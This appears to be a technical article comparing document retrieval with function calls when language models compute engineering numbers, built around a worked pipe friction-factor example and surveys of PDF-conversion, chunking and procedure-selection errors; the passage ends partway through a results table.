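# Document retrieval versus function calls when language models answer engineering questions with numbers

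## Two ways to get a number from a language model

Much of an engineer's work is following set procedures to turn measurements into other numbers, such as the pressure a pipe loses or the traffic a road can carry. The procedures are in manuals and standards, and engineers have long used software to carry them out. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, lets people ask for the same numbers in ordinary words.

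A language model can use document retrieval or a function call to answer an engineering question with a number. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a document collection for passages related to the question and gives them to the model, which writes the answer. In a function call, the model names a function and supplies its inputs, and other software runs the function and returns the result. The answers may look identical, but their numbers come from different sources and can be wrong in different ways.

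### A pipe to work with

Water flows through a pipe 0.15 m wide, with an inner wall roughness of 0.000045 m, at a Reynolds number of 100,000. What is the friction factor? This question is adapted slightly from the test set in Kodathala and Vunnam's *Can Large Language Models Solve Engineering Equations?* (2026).

The Reynolds number, Re, is the ratio of inertial to viscous forces in a fluid. It equals speed times pipe diameter, divided by the fluid's kinematic viscosity, and has no unit. Flow in a pipe is orderly (laminar) below roughly 2,000 and turbulent above roughly 4,000, so this water, at 100,000, is well into the turbulent range. At 20 °C water has a kinematic viscosity of about 0.000001 m²/s, so the speed is 100,000 × 0.000001 / 0.15 = 0.667 m/s.

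The Darcy friction factor, f, measures how strongly the pipe resists the flow. (Some textbooks use the Fanning factor instead, which is a quarter as large.) For turbulent flow, engineers take f from the Colebrook equation, where ε is the roughness and D the diameter:

1/√f = −2 log₁₀( (ε/D)/3.7 + 2.51/(Re × √f) )

Because f appears on both sides of the equation, the usual method is to guess a value, put it into the right-hand side, and repeat with the result. For a first guess of 0.02, the roughness term is 0.0003/3.7 = 0.00008108 and the other term is 0.00017748. The logarithm of their sum is −3.5874, so 1/√f is 7.1749 and f is 0.01943. A second round gives 0.01947 and a third gives the same value, so f is about 0.0195.

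What the engineer usually wants is the head loss, the height of water that the pump must supply to overcome friction. For 100 m of this pipe:

h = f × (L/D) × v²/(2g) = 0.01947 × (100/0.15) × 0.667²/(2 × 9.81) = 0.294 m

The word "smooth" in the original question can mislead, because the question also gives the pipe a roughness. Someone who took it literally and set the roughness to zero would get a friction factor of 0.0180 and a head loss of 0.272 m, both nearly 8 percent too low.

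### The model on its own

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, software picks one, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. The model produces numbers the same way. Llama 3 treats up to three digits as a single token, while Qwen models take digits one at a time, as Bolton, Tilaye and Day note in *Close enough?* (2026). So "0.0195" is a short string of tokens, and a model can produce it without doing the Colebrook iteration.

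Language models do some arithmetic internally. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes parallel paths in Claude's internal activity as it adds 36 and 59, including one that estimates the sum and another that determines its last digit. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that distinct sets of neurons generate the digits at different positions, even in models that store "347" as one token.

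A model's explanation of its answer may not match how it computed that answer. When the Anthropic team asked Claude how it had added the two numbers, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. For a harder task, finding the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes described a calculation that the researchers could find no trace of. The steps a model writes out are therefore weak evidence of how it reached its answer, although writing them out often improves the result.

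Wrong answers also tend to be nearly right. Bolton and colleagues gave five small models 16,991 multiplications without tools. One of them, Qwen3.5-2B, got 56.4 percent right, and its wrong answers were off by only 1.1 percent on average. These models are tiny by current standards and had to answer immediately, without writing out any steps. Large commercial models do better and often use a tool for larger calculations, so this accuracy rate is a poor guide to theirs. The size of the errors is the more useful finding, because an engineer's usual order-of-magnitude check will not catch a 1 percent error.

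### Through the documents

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) credits Lewis and colleagues with introducing the term RAG in a 2020 paper. Before anyone asks a question, software splits the manual into passages, and an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors close together. When a question arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a vector too, and the system picks the passages whose vectors are nearest. *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (2026) treats this selection as the main decision in the procedure, because it determines which parts of the collection the language model will see.

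Searching by meaning can find passages that a keyword search misses. In OpenAI's developer guide *Retrieval*, a question about when "we" went to the moon scores highest against a sentence on the first lunar landing, though the two share no words. Under the guide's default settings, each passage is 800 tokens long and overlaps the next by 400, and a search returns at most ten passages. A manual of 100,000 tokens would become about 250 passages, and the model would receive at most 8 percent of the manual's text.

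For the pipe, a good search returns the page with the Colebrook equation and perhaps a table of roughness values. Software adds these to the model's prompt along with the question. The passages supply the equation but not its solution, so the model must either carry out the repeated substitution in its own text or write a friction factor that resembles others in its training data. Either way, it still produces the number token by token, as it would without the passages.

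### Through a function

The function route begins with a schema, a machine-readable description of a function's inputs, with their names, types, units and allowed values. A schema for the pipe would list the diameter in metres, the roughness in metres and the Reynolds number. OpenAI's *Function calling* breaks what follows into five steps. The application sends the model the question and the list of available functions. The model returns a structured request, which for the pipe might be:

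`{"name": "darcy_friction_factor", "arguments": {"diameter_m": 0.15, "roughness_m": 0.000045, "reynolds": 100000}}`

The application, not the model, then runs the function on those values and gets 0.01947. It sends this result back to the model, which writes a sentence for the user or requests another call, for instance to a function that computes head loss.

The language model handles input extraction, which means turning a description in ordinary language into the values a function needs. The word "smooth" can cause an error at this step. If the model sends a roughness of zero, the function will solve the equation correctly but with the wrong roughness for the pipe.

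The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting language models to outside software and data, and it lets a developer offer the same function to many models. Its specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), includes an example function that adds two numbers. The function's schema defines two required inputs, a and b, both numbers. A friction-factor function would differ mainly in having a third input and a much more complex calculation.

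### Four arrangements

It helps to separate where a model gets the procedure from what does the arithmetic, because the common comparison of "AI with tools" to "AI without tools" groups together set-ups that behave differently.

| Arrangement | Source of the procedure | What does the arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| No help | The model's training | The model, token by token |
| Documents | Retrieved passages, as the model interprets them | The model, token by token |
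| Documents with model-written code | Retrieved passages, as the model interprets them | A program that the model has just written |
| Validated functions | Software that people wrote and tested beforehand | The same software |

Model-written code and validated functions are the easiest to confuse, since a computer does the arithmetic in both, but nobody has tested a program that the model has just written. In Python, for example, the `log` function is the natural logarithm, whereas the Colebrook equation needs base 10. A program that uses `log` in the equation converges without an error message to a friction factor of 0.00425, about a fifth of the correct value.

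Retrieval is itself a kind of tool, as Minneker (2026) points out in the university lecture *Retrieval-Augmented Generation and Tool Use*. A model can request a document search through the same sort of structured call that it would use for a calculator. So a function call in a system's log is only weak evidence of which method produced a number. The methods differ in whether the call returns text for the model to work from or a value that software has computed.

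Real systems also combine these arrangements. Tamaru and Ran (2026), in *CrossTraffic*, describe a road engineering system that retrieves passages when a user wants an explanation but uses a tested library to produce every number. In the study behind the pipe question, models wrote the equation and a standard solver found its root. A medical experiment, *Large language model agents can use tools to perform clinical calculations*, tested models separately under four conditions: unaided, with retrieval, with a code interpreter, and with purpose-built calculators. The calculators reduced wrong answers the most.

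### What "grounded" means

Developers call answers from both routes "grounded", meaning that something outside the model supports them. In the survey by Tang and colleagues, that support is retrieved evidence, and OpenAI uses "grounded response" the same way for answers built on search results. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* uses the word for retrieved evidence and also for "grounded computations", which come from running software. Minneker defines grounded generation by whatever the tool calls return, which includes both retrieved evidence and computed results.

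The two kinds of support protect against different mistakes. An answer grounded in a document can quote the Colebrook equation correctly and still report a wrong friction factor, such as 0.025. If the model calls a function instead, the answer contains the value the function computed, provided the model copies it correctly, but the inputs may be wrong. For example, if the model reads 15 cm but sends 15 as the diameter in metres, the function returns 0.0180, which looks reasonable for a water pipe.

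### Verification and validation

Calling a function "validated" is a claim about both its code and the procedure the code implements. Verification checks that the code follows the written procedure. Validation checks that the procedure matches reality within a stated range of conditions.

Tamaru and Ran verify their library by running it against the manual's worked examples and its own earlier versions whenever someone changes the code. Their input limits have more to do with validation. The system accepts lane widths from 9 to 12 feet because the manual's empirical data cover that range.

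A function can pass verification and still give a misleading result. If the water in the pipe slows until the Reynolds number is 2,000, a correct implementation of the Colebrook equation returns a friction factor of 0.0497. But the equation describes turbulent flow, and flow at that speed is normally laminar, with a friction factor of 64/Re, or 0.032. The result is therefore 55 percent too high. A rule check, which tests the inputs before the calculation starts, can reject such a request.

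### Measuring how wrong an answer is

Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the difference between computed and reference values, in the units of the quantity. Suppose three attempts at the pipe's head loss give 0.300, 0.250 and 0.400 m, against the correct 0.294 m:

MAE = (0.006 + 0.044 + 0.106) / 3 = 0.052 m

Relative error is the size of the error divided by the true value. For the answer of 0.250 m:

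relative error = 0.044 / 0.294 = 0.15, or 15 percent

An MAE is hard to interpret without its unit and the usual size of the quantity. An error of 0.5 is small for a road speed in miles per hour but far too large for a friction factor near 0.02. Relative error has no unit, but it grows sharply when the true value is close to zero, and a few very wrong answers can dominate its average. Rounding also matters, since writing 0.01947 as 0.019 gives an error of 2.4 percent.

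Both measures also leave out the direction of the error. Head losses of 0.250 m and 0.338 m are equally far from the true value, but an engineer who trusted the lower figure could choose a pump too weak for the pipe.

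## What is lost between the manual and the retrieved passage

Retrieval software converts a manual's pages to text, cuts the text into passages, and searches them. Each step can damage engineering content, because much of its meaning depends on layout, such as a raised exponent, a column heading, or a condition that appears once at the start of a section. The model receives only the retrieved passages, usually with no sign of what is missing.

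### Reading the PDF

A PDF made on a computer stores characters and their positions on the page, but not which of them form a heading or a paragraph, as the *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026) explains. Converter software has to work out the structure from the positions. A scanned manual stores only pictures, so the software must recognise the characters first. The search software and the language model work from the converter's text and cannot correct it.

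Equations are difficult to convert because their meaning depends on where the symbols are placed. The Colebrook equation has fractions inside a logarithm and a square root inside one of the fractions. A converter that writes out the characters in order might produce `1 f = 2 log10 ε/D 3.7 + 2.51 Re f`, without the minus sign, the roots or the brackets. A good language model could probably repair such a famous equation from its training, but would be less likely to repair a little-known formula from a regional standard. Smaller errors can do more harm because the result still looks plausible. If the decimal point in 3.7 disappears and the model uses 37, the pipe's friction factor comes out at 0.0182 instead of 0.0195, which is nearly 7 percent too low.

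Software that converts documents to text sometimes misplaces decimal points. Tamang, Vyas and Hazarika examined the converted text of a 780-page financial report from an Indian state in *Beyond Top-K* (2026). In one table, the printed interest rates of 11.00 and 10.00 percent had become 1100 and 1000 because the converter had put the decimal points in the cells below. Only 0.09 percent of the rows with numbers contained an error of this size. But almost all the detached decimal points were in two of the report's statements, so a question that depends on either statement is more likely to be affected than the average suggests.

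*Benchmarking Document Parsers on Mathematical Formula Extraction from PDFs* (Horn and Keuper, 2025) provides the most direct measurement of how well equations survive conversion. It tested 21 converters on 100 artificial pages containing 2,052 formulas, and a language model scored each result from 0 to 10 for how well it preserved the formula's meaning. The best converter, an AI model that works from an image of the page, averaged 9.76. Three free tools that many developers use, pypdf, PyMuPDF4LLM and GROBID, averaged 7.69, 6.67 and 5.70. Even the high scorers occasionally made severe errors. The test pages were also clean, whereas many old standards exist only as scans.

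Newer converters still change values. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) describes a test in which one of them changed a shipping total from $426,370 to $420,370 but kept the correct amount in words. *ParseBench-2* (2026), which sorts conversion errors by severity, puts a changed digit in its most serious class, along with a dropped "not". Either error could reverse the result of a design check. In the set-up that *CroissantMiner* (2026) used, the popular converter Docling left equations as unfilled placeholders, so a passage could define every symbol in an equation that is missing.

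Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OCR Hinders RAG*, measured how document conversion affects answers to 8,498 questions about textbooks, manuals and other documents. They compared hand-corrected text with the output of several converters, and scored how much of the needed evidence reached the retrieved passages. For questions that depended on a formula, the score fell from 74.8 with the corrected text to 59.7 with the best converter. For questions that depended on a table, it fell from 69.6 to 59.8. Final answers scored at least 14 percent lower across all kinds of question.

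Those converters and language models are now old, but stronger models have not removed the problem. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026) gave agents built on three leading models of early 2026 the same documents from three different converters. The agents' average accuracy was 50.4, 38.4 or 31.1 percent, depending on the converter, and was highest with Databricks' own. The choice of converter matters less when a question needs little from tables or equations. *CroissantMiner* found almost no difference between converters when models extracted descriptions of datasets from research papers.

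### Cutting the text

The passages that software cuts from a manual can be very short. *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (2026) describes a system that splits the Chinese concrete and steel codes at their headings. It then divides any section longer than 400 characters at line breaks, with a 50-character overlap between neighbouring passages. Four hundred characters is about 65 words, which is often too short to hold an equation, the definitions of its symbols and the conditions for using it.

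American tables often give the roughness of the pipe's material, commercial steel, as 0.00015, with "feet" in the column heading. If a passage contains the row but not the heading and the model takes the value to be in metres, the friction factor comes out 14 percent too high, at 0.0222. If the passage omits a note that the manual uses the Fanning factor, the model may put 0.00487 into the Darcy formula and report a head loss of 0.074 m instead of 0.294 m. If the sentence restricting the Colebrook equation to turbulent flow falls in the previous passage, the retrieved text contains no warning against using the equation at a Reynolds number of 2,000.

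Tamang and colleagues measured how often this happens in their financial report. Its amounts are in lakh (100,000 rupees) or crore (10 million), and the heading that gives the unit is typically 13 lines above the number. They split the report into passages first by length alone, then with a program that copied the governing headings into each passage. Each time, they counted the passages that contained numbers but no unit, or no year.

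| Passage length, in characters | No unit, simple cutting | No unit, headings copied | No year, headings copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 67.4% | 14.7% | 30.1% |
| 2,000 | 18.0% | 0.3% | 28.9% |
| 4,000 | 5.4% | 0.4% | 27.2% |

Copying the headings nearly solves the unit problem for passages of 2,000 characters or more, but not the problem of missing years, because the report prints the year once for a table that may run over many pages. These percentages come from one document in which 87 percent of the lines are table rows, so they will not apply to a typical manual. But engineering tables also run over several pages and keep their units in the headings.

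*GEMS-RAG* (Azad, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a further difficulty with standards, using the US manual on traffic signs and signals. The manual labels each provision as a standard, guidance, an option or support, in descending order of authority. Without the label, a model may be unable to tell a requirement from advice. The paper's system therefore stores every passage with its label, chapter and section, and with links to the figures and tables it cites. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) takes a simpler approach. Its software splits the text only at headings, which it finds by their type size and numbering, and keeps each figure with its section.

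*Parser, Chunking, and Embedding Interactions in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) suggests that developers should look at how passages are ranked before they look at how documents are converted and split. It tested combinations of converters and splitting methods on Indian government regulations. Nearly all the evidence survived in some passage, and most of the differences in performance came from the ranking. However, the survival measure covers only whether the evidence is present somewhere, so it may miss a number that has lost its heading.

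### Similar text, different equations

The usual measure of how close two vectors are is cosine similarity, which for a question vector q and a passage vector p is

similarity = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

The numerator is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. *Knowledge-Grounded Agentic Large Language Models for Multi-Hazard Understanding from Reconnaissance Reports* (Kuai, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for searching reports on earthquakes and floods in which each vector has 1,536 entries. Those entries have to represent everything in the passage, including its subject, vocabulary and any numbers.

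Embedding models capture numbers poorly. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 of them on questions such as who owns over 15 percent of a company, with two possible answers that were identical except for the figure, 20 percent or 5 percent. The models placed the right answer closer to the question only 54 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50. With four-digit whole numbers they did no better than chance. The test sentences were artificial and about finance, but an engineering manual may well describe friction in laminar and turbulent flow in almost the same words, with the main difference being the limit, "for Reynolds numbers below 2,000" or "for Reynolds numbers above 4,000".

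Equations cause a similar problem, because formulas with very similar structures can have distinct meanings in different fields, as *SSEmb* (2025) points out. *MathNet* (2026) tested whether embedding models could find the match for a competition mathematics problem in a collection of 117,088 problems and altered versions of them. The best models ranked the match first only about 5 percent of the time, though one of them placed it in the top ten 84 percent of the time. An engineer's search could similarly return ten friction equations with no indication of which one applies.

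Many systems therefore rank twice. Kuai and colleagues use vectors to select 50 passages, then rank those with a slower model that processes the question and each passage together, and keep the best five. When Azad and colleagues removed this second ranking from the traffic manual system, the overall score fell from 88.1 to 83.4 out of 100, the largest drop among the parts they removed.

Searching for exact words can also help. On the Indian financial report, Tamang and colleagues had the same language model answer 51 questions with different search methods. It got 15.7 percent right with vector search, 35.3 percent after they tuned the settings, and 51.0 percent with ordinary keyword search. They added some of the questions partway through, knowing that passage search handles such questions poorly, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere.

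### Why a procedure is harder to find than a fact

A question about a single fact needs one good passage. The head loss in the pipe could need six: the viscosity of water, the roughness of steel, the definition of the Reynolds number, the limits of turbulent flow, the Colebrook equation and the head-loss formula. If a procedure needs m passages and the search finds each with probability r, independently of the others, then

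probability of finding all of them = r^m

If a procedure is split across six passages and a search finds each one independently with a probability of 0.9, it would retrieve the complete procedure only about 53 percent of the time (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). To retrieve it 95 percent of the time, the search would have to find each passage with a probability of 0.991.

Treating the passages as independent is a simplification. Passages from the same page often resemble the question in the same way, so the search tends to find or miss them together, which raises the chance of getting all six. But the search returns a fixed number of passages, so retrieving one can leave no room for another, and a system that returns five cannot deliver six. With r = 0.9 for every passage, the true probability could be anywhere from 0.4, if the misses never coincide, to 0.9, if they always do. The value of r also varies between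 passages, since one about friction in pipes resembles the question, while a table of water viscosities may not resemble it at all.

*RARE* (Cho and Lee, 2026) measured the difference between finding some of the evidence and finding all of it. Each question needed one to four facts, and each search returned ten passages. On company financial reports, an OpenAI embedding model found 68 percent of the needed evidence on average, but the complete set for only 43 percent of the questions. For questions needing four facts, a strong search model found all four 66.4 percent of the time on Wikipedia, 27.9 percent on patents, 8.5 percent on financial reports and 5.0 percent on US law. The formula above gives an r of about 0.90 for Wikipedia and 0.47 for law. The main difference was that the specialist collections contain many passages that look alike, as standards often do.

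Common measures of search quality can hide the problem. Azad and colleagues counted a search as successful if at least one relevant passage appeared among the first five results, and they report that their system succeeded on 87 to 88 percent of 150 questions. Most of the marks lost by the best model, Claude Fable 5, were for omitted definitions, exceptions, quantities, thresholds or citations, and few were for wrong conclusions. Such omissions are more serious in a calculation than in a written explanation, because a missing exception or threshold can change the result.

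### The racing rulebook

The largest reported gain from better retrieval in an engineering document comes from tests on the rulebook for Formula SAE, a competition in which university teams design and build a race car. The rulebook is 140 pages long, or about 70,000 tokens. Doris and colleagues turned the rulebook and one team's designs into DesignQA, a benchmark of 1,449 questions in six tasks. *MCERF* (Naghavi Khanghah, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses DesignQA to compare ways of giving the rules to a model.

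In the Retrieval task, the model receives a rule number and must reproduce that rule word for word. The F1 score combines the share of the model's words that belong to the rule with the share of the rule's words that the model reproduced, and 1 is a perfect match. In the simple version, software cut the rulebook into 250-token passages and gave the model the 15 whose vectors were closest to the question's, about 5 percent of the text. MCERF instead uses a search model called ColPali, which divides an image of each page into patches, represents each patch as a vector, and compares every word of the question with every patch.

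| What the model received | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | not reported | 0.05 |
| 15 passages from simple retrieval | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Pages found by their images | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| The same, plus keyword search | not reported | 0.95 |
| The whole rulebook | 0.88 | not reported |

When retrieval was poor, changing the model had little effect on the score, but better retrieval raised it greatly. Naghavi Khanghah and colleagues attribute the gain to the page images, which preserve the headings and rule numbers that text extraction loses. It is less clear that page images work better than the whole rulebook, because their scores of 0.93 and 0.88 come from different models. With GPT-4o, the whole rulebook scored 0.88 and page images scored 0.61. The team also ran each configuration only once.

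The task exaggerates the weakness of simple retrieval. A label such as "V.1.1" has almost no meaning for an embedding model to capture, but a keyword search could match it exactly. The study did not test keyword search alone, which might have found many of the rules with little computation. A high score for copying a rule also doesn't show that a model can apply it. A copy of a 40-word rule that leaves out only the word "not" would still score 0.99.

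The other tasks show smaller gains. In one called Dimension, the model decides whether an engineering drawing complies with a rule, which sometimes requires arithmetic. GPT-4o was right 68 percent of the time with simple retrieval, 75 percent with page images and 83 percent with the whole rulebook. In Compilation, the task most like assembling a procedure, the model must list every rule relevant to a term such as "suspension". GPT-5-mini scored 0.47 with simple retrieval and 0.56 with the best version of MCERF. It lost some marks for listing a rule's subsections instead of the rule itself, but a fixed number of retrieved pages also may not include every relevant rule.

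### Giving the model the whole manual

Many models can take in several hundred thousand tokens at once, so a developer can skip the search and supply the entire document. Hamilton, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* with 162 questions about the safe use of a manual milling machine, a computer-controlled lathe and a robot arm. Two small models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano, answered every question both with retrieved passages and with all three machines' manuals in the prompt, which gave 324 matched pairs of answers.

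The models were right 73.1 percent of the time with the full manuals and 65.4 percent with retrieval by meaning. In 52 pairs of answers, only the one from the full manuals was correct, and in 27, only the one from retrieval was. A split that uneven would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.005). Retrieval by keyword did worse than retrieval by meaning, at about 61 percent, though it did better on the Indian financial tables. The better retrieval method seems to depend on whether the answer is in prose or in rows of numbers.

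These figures also give a rough idea of how many errors retrieval causes. With retrieval, the models got 112 of the 324 answers wrong. Supplying the full manuals corrected 52 of these, or 46 percent. That probably overstates retrieval's share of the errors, since some answers would change between any two runs, and the full manuals also introduced 27 new errors. In addition, GPT-5 Pro, which graded the answers, sometimes marked a model wrong for correctly replying that the manuals did not contain the information.

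Using the full manuals cost 26 times as much per question as retrieval, because the models processed about 248,000 tokens each time instead of 8,400. Hamilton and colleagues suggest using retrieval by default and the full text when the search seems unreliable or a question draws on several sections. This would suit many engineering procedures. But the full text comes from the same converter as the retrieved passages, so it contains the same garbled equations and misplaced decimal points.

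### Which errors better retrieval can repair

An error counts as a retrieval error when the text the model needed never reached it, or arrived without its unit, definition or condition of use. Developers can prevent many of these errors by splitting the manual at headings, copying table headings and limits into each passage, combining keyword and vector search, ranking the results twice, following cross-references, or treating each equation as a separate passage. Systems that combine several of these measures do better than simpler ones. On the traffic manual, the system built by Azad and colleagues scored more than 10 percent higher overall than three existing retrieval methods with each of the three language models tested.

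No search method can correct a conversion error such as a missing decimal point. The developer must instead use a better converter, check the important equations and tables by hand, or give the model an image of the original page.

To separate both kinds of error from the rest, researchers can give the model the right page, correctly converted, and check whether its answer is still wrong. Any remaining errors come from how the model uses the page, such as when it applies a correctly retrieved equation to the wrong case, and better retrieval cannot remove them. Zhang and colleagues ran this test on two small models that are now well out of date. On questions that depended on a formula, the models' answers scored only 34 out of 100 for overlap with the correct wording, though current models would do much better.

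## Plausible calculations that follow the wrong procedure

A model with the right page in its prompt can still calculate the wrong thing. It may pick the wrong equation, skip a step, or apply a method to a case the method does not cover. The resulting procedure looks plausible but is invalid, and it gives the right answer only by luck. Research on highway capacity uses the term "semantic hallucination" for this. A calculator does not prevent such errors, because all the arithmetic may be correct.

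### Six kinds of error

Studies that sort wrong answers by cause produce similar lists. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) distinguishes wrong formulas, wrong assumptions, misread inputs, unit errors, invented data and arithmetic slips. *From Scores to Steps* (2025) uses much the same categories for medical calculations, and *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?* (2026) includes formulas used outside the conditions in which they hold. The table below applies such a list to the pipe, whose correct head loss is 0.294 m.

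| Error | Example | Head loss |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong equation | The model uses a head-loss formula with an extra 4 in it, meant for a different friction factor | 1.18 m |
| Method outside its range | The model finds f from a shortcut for smooth pipes, 0.316/Re^0.25 | 0.268 m |
| Omitted step | The model guesses f = 0.1 and substitutes once instead of repeating | 0.262 m |
| Misread unit | The model uses 32.2 for gravity, which is the value in feet | 0.090 m |
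| Invented value | The question gives no roughness, so the model assumes that of cast iron, 0.00026 m | 0.368 m |
| Arithmetic slip | The model writes 0.667² as 0.545 | 0.361 m |

Recomputing each line would catch only the arithmetic slip. A rough estimate of the answer's size would not help much either, because two of the other errors change the answer by only about 10 percent.

Stopping too early is a common way to omit a step. Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* that when an equation needed repeated substitution, models answering in prose often substituted only once, or said that repetition was needed without doing it.

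Doing the steps in the wrong order can matter even more. Suppose half of a 100 m pipe is 0.10 m in diameter and the other half is 0.20 m. Santa Clara University's *Chapter 4 Water flowing in pipes* gives a version of the head-loss formula in which the loss, for a given flow, is proportional to 1/D⁵, where D is the diameter. The right procedure is to compute the loss in each half and add the two. A model that averages the diameters first will calculate the loss for a pipe 0.15 m in diameter and get only about a quarter of the true loss, if the friction factor stays the same.

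### Two quantities called "friction factor"

The Fanning factor is a quarter of the Darcy factor because the two treat differently a 4 that appears when the forces on the water balance. In steady flow, the pressure difference Δp acting on the pipe's cross-section equals the drag of the wall on the water, where τ is the drag per unit of wall area:

Δp × πD²/4 = τ × πDL, so Δp = 4τL/D

The Fanning factor is τ divided by ρv²/2, where ρ is the water's density. Putting this into the equation and converting pressure to a height of water gives

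h = 4 × f(Fanning) × (L/D) × v²/(2g)

The Darcy factor includes the 4, so its formula is the same without the 4 in front. Each formula gives the right head loss when used with its own factor.

A model that mixes them up, for instance because a retrieved passage lacks the manual's note on which factor it uses, would put the pipe's Fanning value, 0.0049, into the Darcy formula:

L/D = 100/0.15 = 666.7

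v²/(2g) = 0.667²/(2 × 9.81) = 0.0227 m

h = 0.0049 × 666.7 × 0.0227 = 0.074 m

The arithmetic is correct on every line, but the calculated head loss of 0.074 m is a quarter of the true 0.294 m. If the pump had to overcome only friction, one chosen for 0.074 m would deliver about half the intended flow, because friction loss grows roughly with the square of the speed.

A reader could easily miss this error. Neither factor has a unit, so a unit check passes. The value 0.0049 is also a correct friction factor for this pipe, and a search would turn up tables and charts that agree. A head loss of 7 cm over 100 m does not look absurd to someone unfamiliar with such pipes. The labels are little help either. The Hydraulic Institute, a pump industry body, lists f in its head-loss formula as "friction factor" and identifies it as the Darcy–Weisbach factor only where it introduces the Colebrook equation.

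Two checks can catch the error, but both require knowing that there are two friction factors. One is to look at the formula for laminar flow in the same source, as chemebabak (2011) advises on an engineers' forum, since 64/Re gives the Darcy factor and 16/Re the Fanning factor. The other is to compare the factor with the Darcy value for a perfectly smooth pipe, which is 0.0180 at this Reynolds number, since a rough pipe cannot have less friction than a smooth one.

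People make the same mistake. In *Why is the Darcy friction factor used in mechanical engineering calculations?*, a student asks about a worked solution that puts a Darcy value into the Fanning formula, and the reply calls this "a pretty common mistake". Even chemebabak's warning wrongly describes a result that is a quarter of the true one as "25% less", when it is 75% less. Language models probably learn from pages like these as well as from correct ones.

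Automated checkers often miss this kind of error too. *EngTrace* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) altered a rule in each of 60 correct solutions to engineering problems without changing any digit. One altered solution gives the hydraulic radius of a channel as its wetted perimeter divided by its area, which inverts the correct formula, while the numbers beside it still divide the area by the perimeter. Software that checked the numbers caught none of the 60. Four language models acting as judges caught between 13 and 37 percent, but at least 70 percent of a matching set of one-digit errors.

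### The heat-shield test

In *TPS-CalcBench*, Zheng, Qiao and Huang (2026) tried to measure invalid procedures separately from wrong answers. Their 420 problems concern heat shields for vehicles that fly at more than five times the speed of sound. Many familiar airflow equations no longer hold at such speeds, so choosing the right one is a large part of the work. All the problems come from one graduate textbook, and an engineer could solve them by hand. Software extracted 4,560 candidates from the book, and automatic filters and human reviewers removed more than 90 percent of them, often because they were incomplete or were not really problems.

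Each solution received two separate assessments. The first compared the answer with the reference value and counted it as exact if the relative error was below 1 percent and acceptable if it was below 10 percent. For the second, another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, read the whole solution next to the reference solution and gave 0, 1 or 2 marks on each of eight criteria. The overall score is a weighted average:

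score = 100 × sum of (weight × marks/2)

Formula selection has the largest weight, 0.20. Units, arithmetic and reading the inputs have 0.15 each. Physical plausibility, interpretation and presentation have 0.10 each, and stating assumptions has 0.05.

The paper's text refers to 13 models, but its results tables list 12. GPT-5.2 scored highest at 87.9, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.7, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 71.8, and two MiniMax models scored about 13. GPT-5.2's answers were exact on 51.9 percent of the problems and acceptable on another 29.0 percent. It averaged 93.1 on Newtonian theory, a simple and widely published way to estimate pressure, but 12.0 on viscous interaction, a specialist topic. This suggests that much of the difficulty is knowing the specialist equations, since the arithmetic is unlikely to be that much harder.

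Zheng and colleagues call a solution "right answer, wrong reasoning" if its answer is within 10 percent of the reference but its overall score is below 70. These made up 12.6 percent of GPT-5.2's solutions and 14.3 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Among right answers alone, the shares were 16 percent for GPT-5.2, 23 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 40 percent for Gemini 3 Flash, a much weaker model on this test.

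One problem required a proof that certain forces on a vehicle stop depending on its speed once it flies fast enough. GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 both reached this conclusion, so a check of the conclusion alone would have passed both. But GPT-5.2 used a theory that holds only at moderate supersonic speeds and scored 20 out of 100, while GLM-5 used the correct high-speed theory and scored 100.

However, the 70-point threshold is a poor test of whether a procedure is valid. A solution that used the wrong formula but earned full marks otherwise would score 80 and count as good reasoning, while one with the right formula would score 67.5 and count as wrong reasoning if it had a small arithmetic slip and no stated assumptions, interpretation or clear layout. In practice, a wrong formula usually lowers the marks on other criteria too, as it did in the case above.

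In a study by Gull and colleagues, fifteen human experts labelled every step in 300 solutions to more ordinary engineering problems. They found far fewer conceptual errors behind correct answers than the heat-shield test did. Of the 178 wrong steps in solutions with correct answers, 175 were calculation slips. Correct answers that rest on an invalid method may therefore be common in specialist fields and rare elsewhere, or the heat-shield test may overstate how common they are.

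### What a calculator and a set of formulas added

Zheng and colleagues then tested some of the models with three kinds of help. In the first condition, a Python interpreter carried out each arithmetic step. In the second, the model received a one-page sheet of the 20 formulas used most in the test. In the third, software searched a collection of 847 equations, each stored with the speeds and other conditions under which it applies and a note on what goes wrong outside them. The search favoured equations that matched the conditions in the problem, and the model had to justify which of the retrieved equations it chose.

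| Model | Score without help | Calculator | Formula sheet | Equation search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87.9 | +2.1 | +2.3 | +2.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 79.2 | not tested | not tested | +4.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77.8 | not tested | not tested | +5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.8 | +2.7 | +5.0 | +7.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.2 | not tested | not tested | +15.2 |
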